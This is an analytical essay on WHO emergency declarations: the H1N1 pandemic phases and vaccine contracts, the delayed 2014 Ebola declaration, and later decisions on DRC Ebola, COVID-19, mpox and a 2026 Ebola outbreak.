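The PHEIC and the pandemic phases were separate instruments, although the same Emergency Committee advised on both. The PHEIC comes from the binding International Health Regulations, while the phases came from WHO's guidance on preparing for influenza, which it first issued in 1999 and revised in 2005 and 2009. Under the 2009 version, the last three steps were:

- **Phase 4:** a new influenza virus is passing between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community.
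- **Phase 5:** it has caused sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions.
- **Phase 6:** it has also done so in at least one country in another region.

None of these conditions concerns how ill people become. Shortly before the move to phase 6, Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official who briefed reporters on the outbreak, told them that the move would not mean more people were becoming seriously ill. The public tended to interpret the move differently. Abeysinghe argues in *Action and Inaction* that WHO judged the risk from H1N1 by its novelty and spread, whereas the public judged it by its severity. Most people thought of it as "the flu", a familiar and usually mild illness, although virologists considered it a new virus.

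### What phase 6 set off

*The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) reports that several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers, which would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Governments had agreed some of these contracts in 2006 and 2007, after a bird flu scare. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, led the inquiry for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that then had 47 member states.

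France ordered 94 million doses, enough to vaccinate 47 million people twice, and later cancelled 50 million of them. By March 2010 only 5.7 million people had been vaccinated. France had sold some doses abroad and still held 25 million that would expire by the end of the year. Flynn puts the final bill at €365 million, or about €64 for each person vaccinated. These figures come from a critic and predate the reports of the French parliamentary inquiries, but demand was also low in other countries. In December 2009 Germany, Italy, Ireland and the United Kingdom, like France, reported that only about 10% of their people had received the vaccine.

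Some of this surplus was unrelated to how dangerous the virus was. Governments had expected everyone to need two doses, but trials then showed that one was usually enough. Vaccine was also scarce at first, and public interest had faded in some countries by the time supplies had grown.

Poland had no such surplus, because its government refused the terms the companies offered. The state would have had to take responsibility for side effects and pay up to two or three times the price of seasonal vaccine. WHO made the same declaration for Poland and France, and it didn't oblige either country to buy anything. The parts of the response that followed automatically from the declaration did so because of contracts that governments had chosen to sign.

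Advance agreements also helped in some cases. WHO already had a stockpile of the antiviral drug oseltamivir and a list of poorer countries to receive it. It began shipping three million courses of treatment straight after moving to phase 5, and delivered them within a month. It had no advance agreement for donated H1N1 vaccine. The first manufacturer signed one in November 2009, and deliveries began only in late February 2010.

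### The altered definition

Until 4 May 2009, WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase that day without announcing the change, and on 5 May added that pandemics could be mild or severe. A spokeswoman later called the old wording an error. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist whose motion led to Flynn's inquiry, argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had changed the definition. Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder (2014), in *The WHO's new emergency powers*, similarly accuse WHO of bending its phase criteria to fit a virus that killed relatively few people.

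This charge can be tested by applying WHO's older guidance to the facts of June 2009. The 2005 guidance defined phase 6 as "increased and sustained transmission in the general population", and H1N1 met that description. The guidance mentioned severity only as one factor that might help to distinguish phases 3, 4 and 5. The 1999 version required signs that serious illness and death were likely "in at least one segment of the population". H1N1 probably met that too, since it was causing severe illness in young and previously healthy people. Only the sentence on the website would clearly have ruled out a declaration, so the change did not make the declaration possible.

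WHO still handled it badly. The Review Committee accepted that WHO could reasonably deny having changed its official definition, but concluded that editing the website without explanation had invited suspicion. WHO's reluctance to admit its part in the confusion made matters worse. WHO also published its revised guidance on 25 April, the day it declared the PHEIC. The revision had been under way for years, but outsiders could easily conclude that WHO had rewritten the rules for this outbreak.

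### The secret committee and the drug companies

During the emergency, WHO named only the chair of its 15-member Emergency Committee, the Australian virologist John Mackenzie. It said that secrecy would protect the others from outside pressure. In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, published *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation by two journalists that identified three more members. One of the three had received $3,000 in speaker's fees during 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, a maker of H1N1 vaccine.

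The critics' strongest evidence concerned earlier advice. In 2004 WHO published guidance telling countries that wanted antivirals for a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. The expert who wrote that part was also being paid by Roche, the maker of the antiviral oseltamivir, for lectures and consultancy. He said he had declared his interests to WHO, but WHO did not disclose them to readers. That failure was serious, though it doesn't show that money influenced the 2009 decisions.

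WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, denied that commercial interests had entered her decisions "for one second" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). The Review Committee interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives, read internal documents, and found no sign of attempted or actual commercial influence. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, but WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone.

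Cohen and Carter pointed out that 13 of the 29 reviewers came from the roster of experts from which WHO chooses its emergency committees. One was Mackenzie himself, who later resigned from the review.

The timing of the declaration is better evidence against the theory, because it doesn't depend on trusting the reviewers. Vaccine makers stood to gain from an early move to phase 6, yet WHO stayed at phase 5 for six weeks. By 18 May, Spain and Japan, which are in different WHO regions from Mexico, each had more than 100 confirmed cases. Those counts alone can't show whether the virus was spreading through communities there, which phase 6 required. But when the reviewers surveyed the Emergency Committee, some respondents thought the declaration had been unduly delayed, and none thought it premature.

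Keeping the Emergency Committee's membership secret did harm even if no member did anything wrong. Journalists blamed members of WHO's vaccine advisory group, whose names were public, for advice that the group had never given. WHO published the committee members' names and interests when the emergency ended in August 2010, but by then critics had had more than a year to speculate about them. The Review Committee concluded that WHO should have named the members from the start.

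### Whether the alarm was false

Whether "false alarm" is a fair label depends partly on how many people died. The 18,500 confirmed deaths are a minimum, because many people died without being tested. Clift mentions a possible global total of 280,000, about 15 times as many. Even that figure is small compared with the catastrophe planners had feared, and Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder describe H1N1 as hardly worse than seasonal influenza.

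That comparison does not account for the ages of the people who died. In the United States, 87% of deaths were among people under 65. For children, the risk of death was about seven times as high as in a typical influenza season, and for working-age adults it was 12 times as high. Someone who dies at 30 loses several times as many years of life as someone who dies at 80, so a similar number of deaths can mean many more years of life lost.

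**The PHEIC** was not a false alarm. In late April, WHO knew that a new virus spread easily between people, had reached two countries and seemed to be killing healthy young adults in Mexico. The risk of international spread and the potential need for a coordinated response were both clear, so the declaration was justified at the time. Events then bore it out, as the virus reached three more countries within two days and eventually more than 200 countries and territories.

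The move to phase 6 was also correct, because phase 6 was based on the virus's spread, and the virus had spread. If there was an error, it was that the move came too late.

**The severity message** is harder to judge because the early figures conflicted. By 18 May, Mexico had reported 68 deaths among 3,103 confirmed cases (2.2%) and the United States five among 5,123 (0.1%), so the virus looked more than 20 times as deadly in Mexico. When doctors mainly test the sickest patients, they miss many mild cases and the death rate looks too high, but nobody could yet be sure that this explained the whole gap.

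The final resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), states that WHO "vastly overestimated" the seriousness of the pandemic at the outset, but this doesn't fit WHO's formal assessment. On 11 May 2009, WHO described the illness outside Mexico as very mild in otherwise healthy people. On 11 June, Chan said she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days, and that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully.

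Other statements gave a different impression. In April Chan had told reporters that "all of humanity" was under threat during a pandemic, and in May she wondered aloud whether this was "the calm before the storm". WHO never defined "moderate", and its advisers had discussed a scale with "moderate" as the lowest level because some of them disliked the word "mild". After declaring phase 6, WHO stopped holding regular press conferences on the pandemic, when people most needed the phase explained. It kept its highest alert in place for 14 months.

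Gerd Gigerenzer, a German expert on risk communication, told Cohen and Carter that WHO had failed to convey how uncertain it was. He also criticised WHO for keeping its estimate of two billion cases after a winter in which only one or two people in 1,000 were infected in Australia and New Zealand. If that count covers only confirmed cases, it is weak evidence against the estimate, because most people with mild influenza never get tested. His complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because a published range of possible death tolls, with a rough probability for the worst, would have been more useful to a health minister than the word "moderate".

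The response was excessive in hindsight, at least in countries such as France, but much of it was reasonable when governments ordered it. Suppose that vaccination would prevent 5,000 deaths in France in a severe pandemic and almost none otherwise, and that the government would pay €1 million to prevent each death. Vaccination would then be worth €5 billion in a severe pandemic. At a cost of €365 million, buying the vaccine is worthwhile if the chance of a severe pandemic is above about 7%. At the same price per dose, the original order of 94 million doses would have cost about €780 million and raised that threshold to about 16%, so the ability to cancel was very valuable.

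Nobody published such a probability, but expert opinion in the summer of 2009 suggests that it wasn't negligible. In August a panel of scientists advising the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle and top of that range were about five times too high. The report came too late to justify WHO's actions in June, but it shows that serious scientists were still worried two months later.

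Governments had to order vaccine before the danger was clear. The first vaccines were ready about 20 weeks after scientists isolated the virus, and manufacturers warned that they would serve customers in the order they signed. A country that waited for the end of the southern winter might have received its vaccine after its own epidemic had peaked. The better criticism is that WHO and governments were slow to adjust after governments had placed their orders. Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic preparations until 2007, thought that WHO had missed reassuring signs from the southern winter.

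Some of the harm came from measures that WHO had advised against. Of 56 countries that answered a WHO survey, six had restricted imports of animals or goods from affected countries. Another report described a country that ordered the slaughter of all its pigs, although there was no evidence that people were catching the virus from them.

### Why a correct finding looked like a mistake

Planners had written their pandemic plans with H5N1 bird flu in mind. That virus killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person. If it had begun to spread easily, planners could have assumed that huge numbers would die. Spread was therefore a reasonable measure of danger for H5N1, and it made sense to tie large vaccine orders to it. H1N1 spread just as the planners had feared, but it caused only mild illness in most people, so its spread was not a good measure of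 its danger.

National responses stayed tied to the spread of the virus. According to the Review Committee, 68% of the 119 national plans that WHO examined followed its phases, and only about half of countries had set their own triggers for activating a response. Stöhr told a reporter that the planning he had worked on always assumed a severe event. He said that moving to phase 6 meant WHO wanted governments to activate their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not". A minister who had just spent hundreds of millions of euros under such a plan would naturally read phase 6 as a finding of great danger. When the danger did not appear, that finding looked wrong, although the virus had spread as WHO had said.

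The same link seems to have slowed the declaration. At the World Health Assembly in May, several countries pleaded with WHO not to move to phase 6 without good evidence of sustained spread. Flynn reports that China, Japan and Britain were among those urging caution. Mackenzie told the reviewers that the committee had wanted to be absolutely certain before the move because it had "a number of ramifications". The committee was supposed to judge where the virus was spreading, but the consequences of declaring phase 6 raised the standard of proof. WHO was therefore under pressure to declare later than its criteria suggested, and was then accused of declaring too soon.

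Adding severity to the definition of a pandemic would have made the label match the spending more closely, but it might have delayed the declaration too long, because severity remained uncertain well past the date by which governments had to order vaccine. The reviewers recommended keeping the definition based on spread, cutting the number of phases and measuring severity separately. Vaccine development and the reservation of factory capacity could then begin once spread was found, and the number of doses each government had to buy would depend on later evidence of severity. Some members of the Emergency Committee also wanted separate groups to advise on the science and the policy.

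## The 2014 Ebola declaration and the causes of its delay

WHO declared a PHEIC over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August 2014, 138 days after announcing the outbreak, when more than 900 people had already died. Critics said it had acted too late, the opposite of their complaint about H1N1 five years earlier. Margaret Chan was still Director-General, and Keiji Fukuda, who had briefed reporters on H1N1, was her assistant director-general for health security. Several writers have concluded that the criticism over H1N1 made WHO too cautious about declaring an emergency over Ebola. That may be partly true, but WHO's internal documents from 2014 mostly point to other causes of the delay.

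### From the first case to the declaration

Ebola spreads through close contact and killed up to 90% of patients in some earlier outbreaks. Kekulé (2015), in *Learning from Ebola Virus*, dates the first case in Guinea to 26 December 2013 and the country's call for help to 13 March 2014. A French laboratory identified the virus about a week later. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) had a malaria clinic in the area and soon warned publicly that this outbreak was different.

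| Date | Reported size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2013 | 1 case, identified later | The epidemic began in Guinea |
| 23 March 2014 | 86 suspected cases and 60 deaths by 25 March | WHO announced the outbreak |
| About 1 April | Cases in Guinea and Liberia | MSF called the outbreak "unprecedented", and a WHO spokesman called it "relatively small" |
| 14 May | Few new cases | WHO reported that the outbreak seemed to be slowing |
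| 4 June | About 425 cases, matching the largest earlier outbreak | Staff in WHO's Africa office suggested declaring a PHEIC |
| 20 June | 528 cases by 17 June | MSF said the outbreak was "totally out of control" |
| 20 July | Nearly 1,000 cases by late July | A sick traveller from Liberia collapsed at Lagos airport in Nigeria |
| 8 August | About 1,700 cases and 930 deaths | WHO declared a PHEIC |

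Most of the public statements in the table come from *Two States of Emergency*, an essay in Limn by the sociologist Andrew Lakoff. The August totals come from EBSCO's *WHO Categorizes West African Ebola Outbreak as International Concern*.

If the decision delay is counted from 23 March, it lasted 138 days, after a detection delay of 87 days. Lakoff dates Guinea's formal notification to 25 March, which would change each figure by only two days. But part of the 138 days was a second detection delay, because WHO lost track of the virus in the spring.

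Official counts fell in April, and by the end of May Liberia had reported no new cases for seven weeks. In mid-May WHO wound down the network of outside experts it had sent. The virus had meanwhile crossed into Sierra Leone, where it spread for at least four weeks before anyone recognised a case. In *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, a history based on interviews and WHO documents, Honigsbaum (2017) blames the false lull mainly on sick people hiding from foreign medical teams and on Guinea's refusal to collect information on suspected cases.

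In Guéckédou, in southern Guinea, MSF noticed that few patients were arriving but an unusually high share of them were dying. Armand Sprecher, an MSF doctor, later explained that at the end of an outbreak he would expect many admissions and few confirmed cases. A handful of patients who arrived close to death suggested that many others were staying at home. WHO was relying on a count that had begun to omit some cases, while the death rate among the patients who did arrive was a second source of evidence.

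The lull ended in June. By then the outbreak was the largest on record, three countries had cases, and WHO's own staff were suggesting a declaration. The 65 days from 4 June to 8 August are therefore the hardest part of the delay to defend.

### What the internal documents show

Associated Press reporters Cheng and Satter obtained emails and memos that WHO staff wrote during the outbreak. Their article, *Emails* (2015), shows that headquarters received strong warnings long before August. In mid-April Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, told a colleague in Geneva that they were seeing "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. Another WHO official, Stella Chungong, called for a drastic change of course.

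On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, told Sylvie Briand that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency, and asked for her advice. Briand, who ran the department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, argued against it because a declaration would oblige WHO to issue recommendations that might hurt the affected countries without helping public health. She saw using the International Health Regulations as "a last resort" and suggested other diplomatic means for now.

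Six days later, in a memo to Chan, Briand, Fukuda and others warned that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, but added that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". In a June briefing note that Honigsbaum quotes, Fukuda told Chan to treat the outbreak as a "sub-regional public health issue".

The memo is the most damaging of the published documents. A PHEIC depends largely on the risk of international spread, and these officials expected the virus to reach three more countries, but they advised against a declaration because of how governments would react. The memo is also hard to reconcile with Chan's later claim that the first sign of a possible global emergency came in late July.

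WHO denied that politics had played any part. According to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*, a spokeswoman said people had misinterpreted the leaked documents. In internal talking points, WHO argued that the borders between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were so porous that spread among them did not justify a declaration. It had wanted to see whether countries without such constant cross-border movement were at risk, and said this became clear only with the Lagos case.

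This argument does not fit the Regulations, which refer to a risk to "other States" and make no exception for neighbours with busy borders. It also means waiting for the spread that a declaration is supposed to help prevent. The reasons officials gave in June concerned diplomacy and economic harm much more than the evidence about the virus, though the reporters published only extracts and officials may have had other reasons that they never wrote down.

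WHO could also have convened an Emergency Committee on Ebola earlier without declaring a PHEIC. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) points out that Chan had by then convened the Emergency Committee nine times over MERS, a respiratory disease found mainly in the Middle East, without ever declaring a PHEIC. Those meetings kept MERS on governments' agendas and produced guidance for them. Chan did not convene a committee on Ebola until August.

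### What the review panels concluded

At the request of WHO's Executive Board, Chan appointed six outside experts, led by Barbara Stocking, to review the response. Their interim report found that it was "still unclear" why the warnings from May to July had not led to an adequate response, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015).

The final report, by the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), was harsher. The panel found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration and said that Chan and her staff had not shown "independent and courageous decision-making". It also found that warnings from experienced staff either had not reached senior leaders or had not impressed them, though the June memo shows that at least one serious warning reached Chan. The panel also criticised a culture that discouraged staff from challenging their superiors,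 and a hope at WHO of managing the crisis through "good diplomacy".

The report lists many causes of the late declaration, including unreliable data, fear of challenging governments, worry about trade, and the earlier criticism over H1N1. It does not rank them or cite the evidence for each. It also notes that WHO could only declare a full PHEIC or nothing, and recommends an intermediate alert that could bring in other countries sooner.

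Harvard's Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine set up a second group of 19 members, led by Peter Piot, one of the scientists who discovered the Ebola virus. The Week's *Ebola crisis* reports that Ashish Jha, the Harvard institute's director, called the delay in sounding the alarm the "most egregious failure". The group placed less blame on Chan personally than Stocking's panel did, and more on confusion over who was responsible for what. CIDRAP's *Ebola review calls for reforms to boost global outbreak response* reports that the group wanted WHO to have safeguards against political pressure.

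### A disease that experts thought they could contain

Statements from the time are strong evidence that experts believed Ebola would burn itself out. The two dozen earlier outbreaks had together infected about 2,200 people and killed 1,500. In May 2014 David Heymann, a former WHO official and a veteran of several Ebola outbreaks, told a meeting in London that the virus was too virulent to sustain its spread if hospitals took proper precautions. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola expert at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), returned from Guinea that month believing that cases had peaked. Neither worked for WHO, so they had no need to protect its reputation, and their confidence was probably sincere.

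Lakoff calls this a failure of "administrative imagination", because officials had classed Ebola as a disease that local care and routine control measures could handle. Even so, by mid-April WHO was coordinating about 65 foreign experts in Guinea, compared with the two to five it had typically sent to earlier Ebola outbreaks.

But the belief that containment was likely was not enough to rule out a declaration. If none of 24 earlier outbreaks had become a regional disaster, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 26 chance, or about 4%, of becoming one. This estimate does not account for the signs that this outbreak was unusual, such as cases in Guinea's capital and infections across the border. With thousands of lives at stake, even 4% may be above the cost-loss ratio.

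This explanation is also much more convincing for April than for June. By June the outbreak had passed the previous record and was growing in three countries, so earlier outbreaks were a poor guide to how it would develop.

### Governments, trade and money

The documents are equally direct evidence that WHO feared offending governments. Guinea shared figures only on confirmed cases and deaths. Pierre Formenty, a WHO Ebola expert, wrote in a trip report that the government wanted to reassure foreigners working in the country's mines. When WHO published higher numbers, Guinean officials took the difference as a threat to their credibility. WHO staff also worried that Saudi Arabia might restrict pilgrims travelling to Mecca that October. A Guinean government spokesman denied that officials had ever tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

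Briand later defended the wait on economic grounds, telling Cheng and Satter that for a developing country a declaration was "sort of a death warrant". Her fear had some basis. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that more than 40 countries went beyond WHO's advice and took measures that significantly disrupted travel or trade. It found that these measures also kept staff and supplies from reaching the affected countries.

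It is less clear that waiting reduced the damage. Governments were reacting to the disease as well as to WHO's announcement, and the outbreak grew more frightening during the delay. By August the epidemic was larger, and WHO still faced the travel restrictions it had hoped to avoid.

These worries differ from a fear of raising a false alarm, because a declaration would have angered Guinea and hurt its trade even if it had proved right. In the cost-loss rule, such harm is part of *C*, the cost of acting, rather than *K*, the credibility lost when an alarm proves false. Publishing a probability might reduce *K*, but it would not have calmed a government that objected to any declaration. The Harvard and London group's call for protection from political pressure addresses this problem better.

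WHO's regional structure explains less of the delay than critics often suggest, because staff in the Africa office suggested the declaration in June and headquarters resisted it. Honigsbaum describes a common view that political appointees in the Africa office would not confront local politicians. According to MSF's head of mission in Guinea, some of the managers WHO sent there had little idea how to handle Ebola. These weaknesses probably damaged the response and the quality of the information.

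Budget cuts are also a limited explanation for the delay. WHO's outbreak department shrank by about a fifth in 2013, and at a meeting on 2 June a WHO scientist warned that the agency was "overwhelmed with outbreaks". Chan also cited stretched resources when a reporter asked on 8 August why WHO had been slow. A staff shortage can explain why WHO missed signals or sent too few people. It is a weaker reason for not declaring an emergency, since the committee met by teleconference and one purpose of a declaration is to persuade others to send money and staff.

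### Whether criticism over H1N1 slowed the declaration

The claim that WHO hesitated because of H1N1 rests mostly on the order of events. Kekulé links WHO's calm tone in 2014 to earlier accusations of alarmism. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* goes further and asserts that WHO's overreaction in 2009 hastened its shift to a passive role and so led to the late declaration. Lakoff says only that WHO "may have been hesitant" for this reason.

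The Stocking panel's support is stronger evidence because its members interviewed senior WHO staff. But the panel does not report what those staff said about H1N1, so readers cannot tell whether an official admitted to this fear or the panel inferred it.

None of the emails and memos that Cheng and Satter quote mentions H1N1. This is only modest evidence against the claim, since officials may not write down that they fear embarrassment. But they were frank in private about other awkward motives, including not wanting to upset governments.

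WHO also declared a PHEIC over polio in May 2014, while the Ebola outbreak was under way, so the criticism had not stopped it from declaring emergencies altogether. But polio was a safer choice, because WHO had spent decades trying to eradicate it, a vaccine existed, and the declaration protected a programme that governments already supported. An agency nervous about false alarms could have declared over polio and still hesitated over Ebola.

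H1N1 may also have affected the decision by changing WHO's procedures. In 2013 WHO adopted a framework for grading emergencies from 1 to 3, which Honigsbaum sees partly as a response to the criticism over H1N1. WHO rated Ebola grade 2, meaning "moderate public health consequences", and raised it to grade 3 only in late July. But this system was separate from the rules for a PHEIC, and Honigsbaum accepts that senior officials could have overridden the procedures.

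The evidence is stronger that WHO and its member states failed to learn from H1N1. The 2011 review had recommended a $100 million emergency fund and a reserve of health workers, but neither existed in 2014. The Stocking panel thought the world would have been far better prepared for Ebola if governments had carried out the review's recommendations. That failure would explain a weak response more readily than a late declaration.

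Caution after H1N1 therefore plausibly contributed to the delay, though by an unknown amount. The confidence of outside experts explains much of the delay in the spring, and the reasons in the June memo are enough to explain the refusal that month.

### Comparisons with other emergencies

Abeysinghe's explanation for the delay does not assume that WHO's attitude changed after 2009. If WHO judged Ebola by novelty and spread, as it had judged H1N1, the outbreak would not have stood out at first. Ebola was far more deadly than H1N1, but it had been known since 1976 and seemed confined to one region. The weak health systems of the affected countries, more than any change in the virus, made this outbreak exceptional.

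The Regulations reflect the same priorities. States must automatically notify WHO of any case of a new human influenza, smallpox, SARS or wild polio, but they first assess an Ebola outbreak against a set of questions. This list governs when a state must report an outbreak, and WHO already knew about this one, so the list cannot itself explain the 138 days. It may show which diseases WHO's officials expected to become emergencies. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* proposes making a country's need for outside help a main condition for a PHEIC, which would have favoured an earlier declaration for Ebola.

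Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg (2018) compared the H1N1, Ebola and 2016 Zika emergencies. According to York University's summary, slow political mobilisation caused almost twice as much delay as poor surveillance. Severity did not speed up the response, since H1N1 was the mildest of the three and brought the fastest action. The number of countries affected did not speed it up either, since Zika had reached 21 before WHO declared an emergency.

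In all three emergencies, the declaration came within days of the first infections among US citizens. Hoffman and Silverberg suggest that such infections may be necessary for a global response. Three emergencies are too few to establish this, and other events may also explain the timing. In 2009, the American infections also brought better evidence because they helped laboratories recognise the new virus. In 2014, two American missionaries fell ill in Liberia shortly after the Lagos case, but Fukuda gave the Lagos case as the reason for the declaration.

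### What an earlier declaration would have changed

From early June to mid-September 2014, national case numbers doubled every 16 to 30 days, according to *Understanding Ebola*. If the response had started earlier, when the outbreak was smaller, and had controlled it at the same pace, the final number of cases would have been proportionally lower. The table shows this simple calculation.

| Response brought forward by | Cases avoided if numbers doubled every 30 days | Cases avoided if numbers doubled every 16 days |
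|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 28% | 45% |
| 30 days | 50% | 73% |
| 65 days | 78% | 94% |

The slower rate is the better guide for June and July, because total reported cases roughly quadrupled between 4 June and 8 August. The epidemic eventually caused about 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths (*“Disease X” and prevention policies*). At the slower rate, starting the whole response 65 days earlier would have prevented almost 9,000 deaths, and starting it two weeks earlier would have prevented about 3,000. The calculation may understate the benefit, since health workers can trace contacts more easily in a small outbreak.

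But these estimates are for an earlier response, and they apply to an earlier declaration only if it would have led to that response.

Large-scale aid followed the August declaration. The United States promised up to 3,000 troops and more than a dozen field hospitals, Britain and France pledged clinics, China sent a laboratory team, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers. Joanne Liu, MSF's international president, had urged Chan on 30 July to use her authority, and said a declaration sent a signal that "nobody can ignore".

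The timing only weakly supports that view. President Obama did not announce the troops until mid-September, more than five weeks after the declaration. In the meantime, news reports showed patients lying untreated in the streets of Monrovia, Liberia's capital. Kevin De Cock, who led the CDC's team in Liberia, believes that the missionaries' evacuation to Atlanta and the case of a Liberian man in Dallas in late September changed world opinion. Bruce Aylward, WHO's top Ebola official, said that the declaration had prompted people to restrict travel, when WHO had hoped for staff and money. A declaration in June, without American patients or pictures from Monrovia, might have brought much less aid.

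An earlier declaration could still have helped in particular places. In June the only laboratory in the border region able to track Ebola was at Kenema, in Sierra Leone, where a researcher recalled "two and half people" monitoring 300 contacts a day. A few dozen extra staff and another laboratory would have made a large difference there, even without a global surge. In one mathematical model, diagnosing 60% of patients within one day of their first symptoms, rather than five, cut the share of people infected from 80% to almost none.

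WHO did not need a PHEIC to send such help, and it insisted afterwards that people confuse a declaration with an operational response. It could have kept its experts in place in May. Heymann said that WHO's network would normally have stayed for 42 days without a case, twice the virus's maximum incubation period. But the Stocking panel found that WHO activated many of its own emergency procedures late because of its judgements about the PHEIC.

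Even a well-funded response depended on local people. In Liberia in August 2014, before most foreign help arrived, De Cock saw people stop touching one another and communities organise their own quarantines. By April 2015 there were more treatment beds than patients, but some people still avoided the clinics out of fear.

A separate Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2014. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, a Congolese scientist who had worked on Ebola for decades, sent teams to win over local communities and arrange safe burials. The outbreak ended within three months, after 66 cases.

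## How WHO declarations changed after 2014, and the fast Ebola declaration of 2026

WHO kept the same definition of a PHEIC after its 138-day delay in declaring one for Ebola in West Africa. It took almost a year to declare one for the next large Ebola outbreak, and it declared one for COVID-19 a week later than about half of its advisers wanted. In May 2026, it declared a PHEIC for Ebola two days after a laboratory identified the virus. That outbreak has still become the second largest on record, with 6,209 confirmed deaths by 2 December.

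### Four decisions under one definition

Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in August 2018. The Emergency Committee met three times over the following ten months without advising a declaration. At the third meeting, on 14 June 2019, it accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and that cases in Uganda "constitute international spread of disease", and it urged other countries to "step up funding and support". The committee concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three parts of the definition, as Mullen, Potter and colleagues showed in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (2020), although its statements seem to cover all three. Members had debated whether a declaration might do harm, and thought that formal recommendations would not improve the response.

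WHO declared a PHEIC on 17 July, after the committee's fourth meeting. The main new fact was a case in Goma, a Congolese city of two million people. Members also hoped that a declaration would make the world "take notice". The definition of a PHEIC does not include that hope or the earlier fear of side effects, and Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) argues that the Regulations allow the committee to consider only the legal criteria.

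The COVID-19 committee voted on 22 January 2020 and tied, the first known tie in any Emergency Committee. WHO said it lacked enough data from China. Members were still almost evenly divided the next day, and the committee judged it too early to declare an emergency. It already accepted that the virus was passing between people, although the lack of such spread had been a reason not to declare an emergency over MERS. A week later, after many more cases in other countries, it advised a declaration. *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), written by one of the committee's 15 members, says one purpose of a declaration is to prompt countries with weak health systems to prepare, so the split vote delayed their warning by a week.

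In 2022 the committee considered mpox, formerly called monkeypox, which had begun to spread in countries with no history of outbreaks. The committee advised against a declaration at its first meeting. After the second meeting, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC without its agreement, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee on whether to declare an emergency. He ended the emergency in May 2023 and declared another over mpox in August 2024.

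Warning signs of that second emergency had appeared in 2023, when cases were rising and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact. Els Torreele, who wrote a report on mpox for the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, told reporters that "a lot of alarm bells were ringing" but nobody really listened until August 2024. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that vaccines had reached wealthy countries after the 2022 declaration but not the DRC, where the disease was most entrenched.

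### The same criteria, read differently

WHO publishes a statement after each committee meeting. Mullen and colleagues read all 66 statements WHO had issued on nine outbreaks by early 2020 and checked each for the three parts of the definition. They found the criteria vague and WHO's use of them inconsistent. The table gives some of their examples.

| Criterion | Read broadly | Read narrowly |
|---|---|---|
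| Extraordinary event | H1N1 and Zika: gaps in knowledge about the virus helped to make the event extraordinary | MERS and COVID-19: the viruses were new and poorly understood, but no statement called the event extraordinary |
| Risk to other countries | Zika, 2016: WHO declared a PHEIC without mentioning this risk | Yellow fever, 2016: the committee acknowledged the risk but advised against a PHEIC |
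| Need for a coordinated response | H1N1, polio and Ebola in 2014: a need for coordination was enough, even if it was already under way | Ebola in the DRC, early 2018: no PHEIC, partly because the response was already "rapid and comprehensive" |

Committees also differed over whether a disease had to have crossed a border already, though the Regulations require only a risk that it will.

These findings are based on WHO's published statements, and members may have reasoned more carefully than those statements suggest. Different diseases can also justify different decisions. But if governments don't know what standard WHO applied, they learn less from a declaration, and even less from a decision not to declare.

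Mullen and colleagues recommend that each statement give the evidence for each of the three criteria. They also want committees not to consider political and social effects, and WHO to deal with unjustified travel bans separately. That would make a PHEIC easier to interpret. But if a declaration reliably leads governments to close borders, and closed borders keep out medical teams, someone has to weigh that harm before declaring. The Director-General is better placed to do so openly than a committee of disease experts.

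A later review, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, covered 101 statements up to November 2023. The statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 since. The mpox statements of 2022 were the first to discuss all three criteria thoroughly, but the statement that ended the mpox emergency did not. The review still found that the criteria were applied inconsistently. However, one person coded all the statements, and such readings are partly subjective. For example, the review found no explicit mention of an "extraordinary" event in the H1N1 declaration, while Mullen and colleagues counted that criterion as met.

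### An alert between silence and a PHEIC

The COVID-19 committee complained in January 2020 that its choice of whether or not to declare an emergency was "restrictive and binary". Tedros agreed and suggested an intermediate level of alert, as the Stocking panel had after the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

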